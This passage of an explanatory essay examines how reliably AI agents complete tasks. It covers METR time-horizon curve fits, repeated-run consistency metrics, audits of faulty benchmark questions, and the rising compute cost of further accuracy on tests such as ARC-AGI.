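For a model with a 12-hour horizon, these fractions put the 99% horizon at about ten minutes, three minutes or 37 seconds. The curves are hard to tell apart between 20% and 80% success, where most of the useful data lies. According to Ord, METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve. METR found that the two predict held-out tasks about equally well.

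In the fits Ord compares, the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the one from METR's curve, a larger gap than the table shows. The ratio varies between models because it depends on the slope and shape fitted to each. A twentyfold difference is more than four doublings of the horizon, or about 17 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that nobody knows which is right.

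### Months per nine

Under all three curves, each further nine takes the same amount of time if horizons keep doubling at a steady rate. For a task much shorter than the 50% horizon, the Weibull formula gives a failure rate of about $0.69\,(t/h)^k$. Cutting that rate tenfold at the same task length requires multiplying $h$ by $10^{1/k}$. For METR's curve, the slope $\beta$ replaces $k$.

| Curve | Growth in 50% horizon per nine | Time if it doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months |
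|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 10 times | 13 months | 23 months |
| METR's curve, slope 0.84 | 15 times | 16 months | 28 months |
| Falling hazard, $k$ = 0.6 | 46 times | 22 months | 39 months |

The 23-month figure is Ord's "two years" for each nine. Coincidentally, it falls within the 20 to 30 months per nine implied by Karpathy's recollection of Tesla.

Under a constant hazard, a model needs a 50% horizon of 69 hours to complete a one-hour task 99% of the time. If the horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every four months, it would reach 69 hours in about ten months. With a shape of 0.6, the model would need a 50% horizon of 1,160 hours, more than half a year of full-time work, which would take about 26 months to reach.

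This forecast assumes that horizons continue to double every four months, although METR's older suite could not reliably measure them beyond 16 hours. It also assumes that the shape or slope stays fixed as models improve, so that the 50% and 99% horizons grow by the same factor. Finally, it assumes that the curve is accurate at success rates where nobody has checked it. Even if all of this holds, each nine could take the same time but cost more than the last, because a developer may use many times more computing power for each doubling.

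OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) bears on the first two assumptions. It estimates how often agents complete OpenAI's own research work without help. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at these success rates had more than doubled in seven months. But their 50% horizon on this work was probably still between two and three hours, far below the figures from METR's suite.

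*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend suggests. If 80% horizons are growing more slowly than 50% horizons, the second assumption is wrong and the forecasts in the table are too optimistic. The evidence is a few months of one company's estimates, for work that keeps changing, so it isn't conclusive. It is still the most relevant test so far because it comes from real work.

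### Why the hazard seems to fall

A falling hazard would be encouraging if it meant that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task, perhaps by learning about the problem or recovering from mistakes. METR's data can't show this directly, because the fits use only whether each attempt passed, not when it went wrong, and they compare short tasks with different, longer ones.

The same pattern would appear if the hazard were constant on each task but some tasks were easier than others. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The average success rate is then 58% at one hour and 36% at four hours. A single constant hazard that gave 58% at one hour would give only 12% at four. The hazard appears to have fallen because almost all the successes at four hours come from easy tasks.

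Ord described this possibility in 2025, and there is good evidence that METR's tasks are mixed in this way. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the older suite. METR makes six attempts at each task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 passed every attempt on about a third and failed every attempt on another third. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks, rather than about two-thirds. The errors are correlated, so voting would not help with the third that GPT-5 always failed.

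In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours. A constant hazard would imply about 21% success on tasks twice as long, but agents managed 35%. A likely cause is that success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If the longer tasks included more monitoring, that alone could have kept their success rate up.

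In the running-sum experiments, where every step was of the same kind, errors became more common as a run went on. This is compatible with METR's data, because each model could become less reliable during a task while the average over many tasks still showed a falling hazard. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to lengthen the same task without changing its difficulty, or record when each attempt first went wrong.

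The reason the hazard falls matters to anyone relying on a forecast. If it falls only because tasks differ, a user who can recognize the easy ones can hand over much longer tasks at 99% reliability than the average curve suggests. If it falls because agents often make mistakes early in a task and fewer later, identifying easy tasks would help less, and developers would do better to focus on preventing mistakes in the first few minutes.

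The low human value of 0.37 has the same ambiguity. In METR's data, people had about a 50% success rate at 1.5 hours and were still above 20% at 12 hours. Ord wrote in 2025 that a constant hazard would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but his own rule of squaring the success rate with each doubling of task length gives 0.4%, so people departed from a constant hazard even more than he thought. A shape of 0.37 fits the data, giving about 22%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, as Ord suggested. But METR pooled people of different abilities, and mixing strong and weak performers also makes the hazard appear to fall. Each AI model has its own curve, which mixes different tasks but not different performers.

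### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon

According to METR, measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths. The rule of three gives the same number for 99% reliability. METR has 228 tasks across all lengths. Adding near-copies of existing tasks would not be enough, since they might all miss the kind of problem the model fails on in practice. The tasks would also have to be very short, which METR says makes them harder to design and time.

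To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need tests with errors in well under 1% of tasks. If 2% of tasks were broken or unfair, even a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero. Wrong answer keys cause the same problem in other benchmarks.

Even the 80% figures are less certain than they look, because METR doesn't estimate the 80% horizon separately. It takes the 50% and 80% horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so a model that improves on very long tasks can get a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon without doing any worse on short ones. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate, doubling every 212 and 213 days in the original paper. That agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two horizons had been measured separately.

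"80% success at one hour" can also mean either an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task of typical difficulty or an 80% average over all one-hour tasks. The average is lower than the chance on a typical task, because unusually hard tasks lower it more than unusually easy ones can raise it. One Bayesian reanalysis, which let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 21 minutes for typical tasks and under a minute for tasks picked at random, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes. Another Bayesian model, by a statistician who works with METR, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the leading models. The average over all tasks matters more to someone who can't tell in advance which tasks are hard, and these analyses differ most on that figure.

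METR also tried a curve that never rises above 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. It fitted about as well as the ordinary curve. If there is such a limit, growth in the 50% horizon alone will not bring 99.9% success on even the shortest tasks. However, METR did not choose 99.5% carefully, and its data don't show whether the limit would lie in the models or merely reflect a few faulty tests.

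### Human reliability as the standard

People fail METR's tasks too, so a fixed threshold may be the wrong standard for judging when AI matches them. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes finding the length below which a model is more reliable than the people METR tested. If the model has horizon $h_m$ and slope $\beta_m$, and people have $h_p$ and $\beta_p$, the two curves cross at the length $t$ given by

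$$\log t = \frac{\beta_m\log h_m - \beta_p\log h_p}{\beta_m-\beta_p}$$

By METR's fit, people had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and an 80% horizon of about eight minutes. GPT-5 was more reliable than people on tasks up to about 4.5 hours. People were more reliable on longer tasks because their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. The task length up to which models are more reliable than people had been doubling every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

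The proposal's advantage is that a model can reach the standard. If METR's human curve held for month-long tasks, people would complete only about 3% of them, so a standard of 50% or 80% would far exceed human performance. The essay therefore warns against concluding from today's short 80% horizons that human-level AI is years away.

However, this method gives very unstable results. As the two slopes become equal, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point moves toward infinity. For Claude Opus 4.5, the crossing point was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, a number the essay says not to take literally. If people are assumed to succeed 50% of the time at 16 hours, instead of the 22% given by METR's fit, the essay's crossing point falls to 36 minutes.

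METR has reason to think its human figures are too low. It thinks the people it tested weren't motivated enough to finish long tasks, and says they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Its 50% and 80% horizons avoid part of this problem because they use only the times of successful human attempts. Comparing models with people would require paying skilled workers to finish long tasks and recording how often they still failed.

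A model that matches people may still not be reliable enough. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%. On the job, people often reach such rates by checking their work and asking colleagues for help, which METR's self-contained tasks leave out. Research cited by METR found that people fail at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time.

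## Repeated runs and corrected benchmarks: reliability near the top of the scale

An average success rate does not show whether a model fails on the same tasks every time. A model that passes 80% of a benchmark may always pass four-fifths of the tasks and always fail the rest, or it may have an 80% chance of passing each one. Researchers can tell these cases apart by running every task several times. They also have to check the benchmark for faulty questions, which can cause more of the recorded failures near the top of the scale than the model's own mistakes do.

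### Counting only tasks that always succeed

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stricter score that counts a task only if all $k$ attempts succeed. In its simulated customer service tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's rules and changes records in the company's database. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and it scored below 25% on the retail tasks when all eight attempts had to succeed.

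Testers often run each task more than $k$ times. If task $i$ has $c_i$ successes in $n$ runs, the score over $N$ tasks, as *WRIT* (2026) writes it out, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\binom{c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain no failure. With four successes in five runs and $k=3$, four of the ten possible sets qualify, so the task counts as 0.4.

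The two kinds of 80% model get very different scores over eight attempts.

| Model | Average | All eight succeed | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the same 80% of tasks every time | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 80% | 17% | 99.9997% |

The 17% is $0.8^8$, the lowest score a model with this average can get. The steady model is better for someone who has to rely on a single attempt and knows which tasks it can do, while the erratic model is better for someone who can check the results and try again. Voting, as in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, would also fix most of the erratic model's mistakes, but it would not help with the 20% of tasks the steady model always fails.

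### The four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of whether reliability keeps up with capability. It uses four dimensions of reliability borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What the researchers did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times under the same conditions | Average of scores for outcomes, actions and resources used |
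| Robustness | Rephrased instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Had a model look for broken rules in the record of each run | 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity |

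The consistency score for outcomes is the average of $(2\hat p-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. An agent that approves the same refund request in three runs out of five scores 0.04 on that task. The steady 80% model would score 1, and the erratic one would score 0.36.

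An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% when the researchers rephrase its instructions scores 0.75 for that kind of robustness. An agent that is 90% confident in an answer scores 0.99 for predictability if the answer is right and 0.19 if it is wrong. Overall reliability is the average of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

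They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They turned off random sampling where the models allowed it, so much of the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is.

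Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The software company causaLens' summary of the February preprint, *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, reports yearly gains on GAIA of about 0.21 for accuracy and 0.03 for reliability. Those figures are provisional, because Rabanser and colleagues later corrected an error in their outcome consistency score. The published version still finds that models often fail on repeat attempts at tasks they can do.

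The dimensions did not improve equally. Most models already coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but rephrased instructions still hurt many of them. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at recognizing which of their answers were wrong. Asking the model therefore would not show a user which answers to check.

### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

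The sevenfold difference between the two slopes exaggerates how far reliability lags behind accuracy, because reliability has less room to rise. Several robustness scores were already close to their maximum of 1. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists robustness of 0.95 and 0.97 on the two benchmarks, and overall reliability of 0.79 and 0.89. The model's accuracy was only 62.8% and 79.5%.

The consistency score also rewards models for failing consistently. Suppose an old model always fails a task and a new one completes it half the time. The new model is more useful, but its outcome consistency on that task is 0, while the old model's is 1. A model can therefore become less consistent as it improves, particularly on hard tasks that it has only just begun to solve. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and suggest that this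 is because larger models can solve a task in more ways. They also note that some models look more consistent on GAIA's hardest tasks, probably because the models keep failing them. All-of-$k$ success is a better measure of how many nines a model has on tasks it can do, because it gives no credit for failing every time.

Rabanser and colleagues answer the more general objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They accept this for a model with 100% accuracy but point out that no current model is close to that on realistic tasks. Until one is, two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how easy their failures are to predict and guard against.

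In *New Paper*, the post that announced the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that unsupervised work where mistakes are serious would need three to five nines of accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. They reject a straight-line extension of their trend, which would bring perfect reliability in three years. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, which is Karpathy's claim about nines, but they also give no measurements of effort to support it.

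### Newer models on repeated runs

Several results from the second half of 2026 contradict a general lag. The clearest is from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46.3% of runs, and its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, averaged over the tasks, was 11.8%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of runs, 12 points more, but its chance of 20 in a row was 46.9%, about four times as high. Claude Opus 5 had a slightly higher chance of 20 in a row, at 47.5%.

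High capability did not guarantee this consistency. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its all-of-20 score was only 17.6%.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 467 tasks that require a long series of calls to other software. Each model completed between 85.4% and 92.3% of the tasks at least once in five runs, but the share completed all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. The leading models' all-five scores were only 1.8 to 3.8 points below their average scores, compared with 26.3 points for the small model gpt-5.4-mini.

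These drops give a rough idea of how many nines of reliability the models have. If a model can do about 90% of the tasks and fails each of those with a small probability $q$, its average is $0.9(1-q)$ and its all-of-five score is $0.9(1-q)^5$. The difference is about $3.6q$, so a drop of 1.8 to 3.8 points implies that $q$ is between 0.5% and 1%. That would be two nines or slightly more on the tasks the model can do, but this is the most favorable reading. If the drop came from a few tasks that the model passes half the time, its failure rate on the tasks it can do would be about 2 to 4%.

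Two other comparisons also find progress:

- *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models solved the tasks within their reach more often across repeated runs. This was true on every benchmark it used except HealthBench, a medical test.
- In *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (2026), all-of-$k$ scores for calling software functions fell by about 10% by the fifth repeat on most benchmarks. In earlier work, some models had lost almost half by the fourth.

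Models become inconsistent again on harder tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gives coding agents engineering tasks in codebases they have not seen before and runs each task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five runs for only 9. For GPT-6 Astra, the counts were 36 and 15. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a Claude Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 every time. A leading model can therefore have two nines on routine work and fail unpredictably on work at the edge of its ability. As benchmarks get harder, more of their tasks lie near that edge, so measured consistency can stay low even as models become more reliable on any fixed set of tasks.

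A model's overall benchmark score can be stable even when its results on individual tasks are not. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied more from run to run than any other model's, but good luck on some tasks offset bad luck on others, so its overall score varied by only 0.4 points, the least of any model.

These repeats still leave wide uncertainty about any single task. By the rule of three, 20 successes in a row show only that the failure rate is below about 15%, so they don't establish even one nine (90% reliability). *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between runs from differences between tasks. Running the same tasks more times reduces only the uncertainty due to variation between runs. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a best all-of-three score of 78.8%,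 for Claude Opus 5. That score covers only 17 tasks, so a slightly different selection could change it considerably.

### Faulty questions in easy tests

When a model fails a task every time, the task may be too hard for it, or the test may be wrong. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right on any task in one class, and failures in that class recurred across attempts. More runs cannot show whether the agents or the test is at fault, so someone has to read the questions.

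*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) corrected samples from fifteen popular benchmarks, most of them easy enough that developers considered them finished. Scores on such tests typically level off at 90 to 95%, and the field attributes the remaining errors to bad questions and moves on. The researchers gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand each question that any model got wrong. If a question was flawed, they corrected its answer or removed it.

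The corrected version of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, leaves out 26 of 300 questions and fixes one. One of the removed problems began with ten cattle stalls and ended with twenty. The corrected version of SVAMP, another math set, leaves out 27 of 300 and fixes three. On eight of the fourteen text benchmarks, faulty questions had caused more than half of the models' recorded errors. They caused 77% of the errors on SVAMP and 48% on GSM8K, but only 5% on a set of high-school math questions. When scores level off, the cause could therefore be mostly faulty questions or almost entirely the models' own mistakes, and readers can't tell which from the scores alone.

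Models still made real mistakes after the cleaning, some on very simple questions. One question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen because there is no spoon, and asks what "got full of ink". Most models, including DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, answered wrongly (the answer key has the coffee). When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated correctly that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake 20% of the time in similar problems where the answer was a prime number.

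These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their particular mistakes are weak evidence about current models. But a developer should not dismiss the last 5% as noise, because several of the failures followed a pattern and would recur whenever a user asked that kind of question.

### Audits of harder benchmarks

Newer benchmarks have had no fewer faults. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and a program grades each solution by running tests. Three engineers checked each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, carried out because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Engineers reviewed the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults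 in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem didn't mention, and others checked for features that it didn't specify.

That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If the faulty tests rejected every correct solution and all the other problems were sound, a model that hadn't seen the answers could score at most about 84%. The slowdown at 81% was therefore close to this ceiling. Models that had seen the answers could score higher. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible.

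OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by humans judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and engineers who reviewed the same suspect tasks counted 249. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but a rate of 80.3% would be too high if about 30% of the tasks were impossible. One reason for the high rate is that some faults make tasks easier to pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, the fault the engineers cited most often was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

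FrontierMath, a set of original problems that take mathematicians hours or days, had the largest share of faults among these three. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, described in Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, followed in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, all models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed broadly the same. A faulty test can therefore rank models adequately and still give a badly wrong estimate of how often they fail.

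| Benchmark | Faulty problems found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (sample) | 27 of 300 | 9% |
| SVAMP (sample) | 30 of 300 | 10% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 82 of 500 | 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 200 to 249 of 731 | 27 to 34% |
| FrontierMath | 147 of 350 | 42% |
| τ-bench airline tasks | 24 of 50 | 48% |

The last row explains why Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 airline tasks. Accuracy was much higher on these clean tasks than on the full set, and the agents' confidence matched their results better. On the faulty tasks, agents had been confident and right but were scored as wrong because of errors in the answer key. Consistency did not reliably improve, so the faulty tasks do not explain the variation between runs.

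Most of these shares are probably too low. Vendrow and colleagues would have missed any bad question on which all the models agreed with the answer key, and OpenAI's engineers read only problems that had already looked suspicious.

### Measuring a third nine

Suppose 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong and a model never gives those wrong answers. At a true accuracy of 99%, it scores 94.1%. At 99.9% it scores 94.9%, and at 99.99% it scores 95.0%. Its failure rate has fallen a hundredfold, but its score has risen by less than a percentage point. On a test of 300 questions, chance alone moves a score by more than that, so progress appears to have stopped.

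Correcting errors in a benchmark removes the false plateau, but the number of questions still limits how much reliability the benchmark can show. In its strongest setting, OpenAI's o1 made no mistakes on the 694 questions in four of the cleaned math sets. That shows a failure rate below about 0.4%, or somewhat more than two nines of reliability. Demonstrating a third nine would require a much longer test, and METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure even a 99% time horizon.

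The test would also need well under one faulty question in 1,000, and expert checking may not be accurate enough to achieve that. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their high-school math questions with an independent set of corrections by human experts. The two sets differed on one question, because the expert had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Programs can write questions and compute the answers, as in the running-sum experiment, so large and nearly faultless tests are easy to make. Two of the three program-generated logic tests that Vendrow and colleagues checked had no faulty questions. Such tests could measure a third or fourth nine, but only for work whose right answer a program can already calculate. For customer service or software engineering, people still have to decide what counts as success, and their mistakes limit how many nines a test can measure.

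## ARC-AGI and the Epoch index: what further points cost in compute

Even a faultless benchmark doesn't show what a score cost. A higher score can come from spending more on the same system or from waiting for a better one, and the two are easy to confuse. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the website of the AI safety group FAR.AI, describes both. Reasoning models become more accurate on many tasks as users pay for longer thinking, so the best results are expensive, but the price of any given level of performance falls quickly.

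### What a better score cost on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the organization that runs the test, two people scored 97% and 98% on the test's private puzzles and together solved all of them. The language model GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024.

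In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of its reasoning model o3 at two levels of spending. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle. With 1,024 samples, and about 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5%. Its odds of solving a puzzle rose from 3.1 to 1 to 7 to 1, a factor of 2.25. If odds grow as a power of compute, a tenfold gain in odds takes

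$$172^{1/\log_{10} 2.25} \approx 2 \text{ million}$$

times the compute. That is far more than the factor of 6 for Hex or even the 10,000 estimated for Stockfish 14. The estimate is rough because it comes from two scores on 100 puzzles. On 400 public puzzles, the odds rose by almost the same factor for about 86 times as many tokens, which implies a factor of about 340,000.

Further gains take so much compute partly because the model repeats some mistakes however often it tries. Even at the higher setting, o3 failed about 9% of the public puzzles, which ARC Prize describes as straightforward for people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that a model's scores typically level off as its thinking time increases. A further tenfold gain might therefore take even more compute than these estimates, or be impossible for that model.

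Newer models reached the same scores much more cheaply. The Gemini 3 prices in the table come from a forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), whose author was unsure of the price for Deep Think, a version that thinks for longer. ARC Prize also verified the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| System | Date | Score | Odds | Price per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 samples | Dec 2024 | 75.7% | 3.1 to 1 | $26 |
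| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | Dec 2024 | 87.5% | 7 to 1 | $4,560 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 75% | 3 to 1 | $0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Nov 2025 | 87.5% | 7 to 1 | about $44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 98% | 49 to 1 | $0.52 |

The price of scoring about 75% fell roughly fiftyfold in 11 months, but paying for more thinking was still expensive. Deep Think cost about 90 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro and had 2.3 times the odds of solving a puzzle. At that rate, raising the odds tenfold would multiply the cost by about 200,000. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 16 times the odds of Gemini 3 Pro at almost the same price. Extending o3's curve to 98% would have given a price of about $1 billion per puzzle.

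The dollar figures for o3 are less certain than the compute ratio because OpenAI never sold the preview. ARC Prize revised them in March 2025 using the price of o1-pro, an older model, and again in December 2025 using o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. The forum post still lists $200 a puzzle for the cheaper run, which implies that the price of a 75% score fell by a factor of 400.

### Why the price fell, and the role of practice

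Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) lists several improvements that make a fixed level of performance cheaper: smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, shorter reasoning, more efficient software for running models, and cheaper computation on newer chips. It does not estimate how much each contributed on ARC-AGI-1.

Practice on similar puzzles may explain part of the fall. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so its effect on the score was unknown. The 100 test puzzles were different, so o3 could not have memorized their answers from its training set, but it could have learned what kinds of rules to expect.

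Such preparation can help a system built for one kind of puzzle do well without much general ability. By the end of 2024, a large ensemble of low-compute programs from ARC Prize's public competition could score 81% on the private puzzles, compared with GPT-4o's 5%. ARC Prize nevertheless regarded o3 as a real advance, because running GPT-4 with more compute could not have produced o3's scores. It speculated that o3 searched through many possible lines of reasoning.

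ARC-AGI-1 can no longer measure much further progress. A score of 98% on 100 puzzles is compatible with a true success rate from about 93% to 99.8%, or odds of success from 13 to 1 to several hundred to 1. ARC Prize has since introduced ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3, which has unfamiliar interactive environments. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 a puzzle.

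### Power laws and an earlier forecast

Steep costs like o3's are familiar from research on training. A model's error rate $e$ often falls as a power of the compute $C$ used to train it:

$$e = aC^{-b}$$

Each further nine then multiplies the compute by $10^{1/b}$, however many nines the model already has. That is 100 times the compute if $b$ is one-half, and a billion times if $b$ is one-ninth. The formula also assumes that the measured error rate can fall to zero, which errors in the answer key prevent.

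In 2020, the MIT researcher Neil Thompson and his colleagues used this kind of relationship to argue that progress in image recognition was becoming unaffordable. They estimated that the compute needed had grown roughly as the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate would take about 500 times as much compute. They concluded that continued progress would need much more efficient methods.

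The o3 results show a similar relationship for compute spent on answering. The model's error rate fell by a factor of 1.9 with 172 times the compute, so the compute required grew as roughly the eighth power of the factor by which errors fell. A forecast based on either curve could be right for that curve's method but wrong for the field as a whole, because developers change their methods.

They have also spent far more. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Five years after his forecast, Thompson coauthored a paper on how quickly efficiency improves. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the price of a given level of benchmark performance was falling five- to tenfold a year.

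### Ord's argument about longer thinking

Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life curve for METR's tasks, argues that recent progress depends on an expensive form of scaling. Developers now train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, and let them write more before they answer. Ord thinks the training helps mainly by teaching models to use longer reasoning well. A company pays for this longer reasoning every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for the training only once.

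Epoch AI explains how Ord compared scaling reasoning with scaling reinforcement learning. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of scores on AIME, a math competition. The score rose from about 20% to about 80% with 100 times as much reasoning, but only from about 33% to about 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning.

In odds, those gains are 16-fold for longer reasoning and 4-fold for more training. A tenfold gain would take about 46 times the reasoning or about 2,100 times the training. Matching the 16-fold gain through training would take two 100-fold increases, which gives Ord's estimate of 10,000 times the training. Each increment also took far less additional reasoning here than on ARC-AGI-1, perhaps because the AIME scores started much lower, when the model could still solve many more problems.

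Ord also estimated costs on METR's tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on tasks of about 45 minutes, but about $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. At the limit of its 1.5-hour horizon, o3 cost about $350 per hour, more than a person would cost.

In its reply, Epoch accepts much of this but doubts that the compute requirements will stay so high. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. In another experiment, which used much less compute, a better training algorithm produced more than twice the slope of a common one. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient at first, because it was a small part of the total training cost. Epoch therefore advises treating the figure of 10,000 with caution.

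Its main objection is that Ord's analysis of METR's tasks includes only models that were the best available at release, so it misses how quickly the same performance gets cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost nearly three times as much, but the total price fell about threefold in eight months. If prices keep falling by a factor of ten each year, a job that costs $50,000 at first will cost $500 two years later.

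Epoch admits that this may be too optimistic. Models below a certain size probably cannot do general work well, however they are trained, and small models that imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle. They also do unusually well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall in price may not apply to real work.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, attributes rising costs to models completing longer tasks. It estimates that leading models do tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, a share that has not grown as models have improved. If the estimate is per attempt, each success costs about 6% of the human price, because half the attempts fail, plus the cost of checking which ones succeeded. This need not contradict Ord's figures, which are for older models near the limit of what they could do.

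### How fast prices are falling

Estimates of the yearly fall in price differ widely, even for similar tests. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on the math test MATH 500, but only 3.2-fold on AIME, another math test. In an Epoch AI report cited in Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each level across models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

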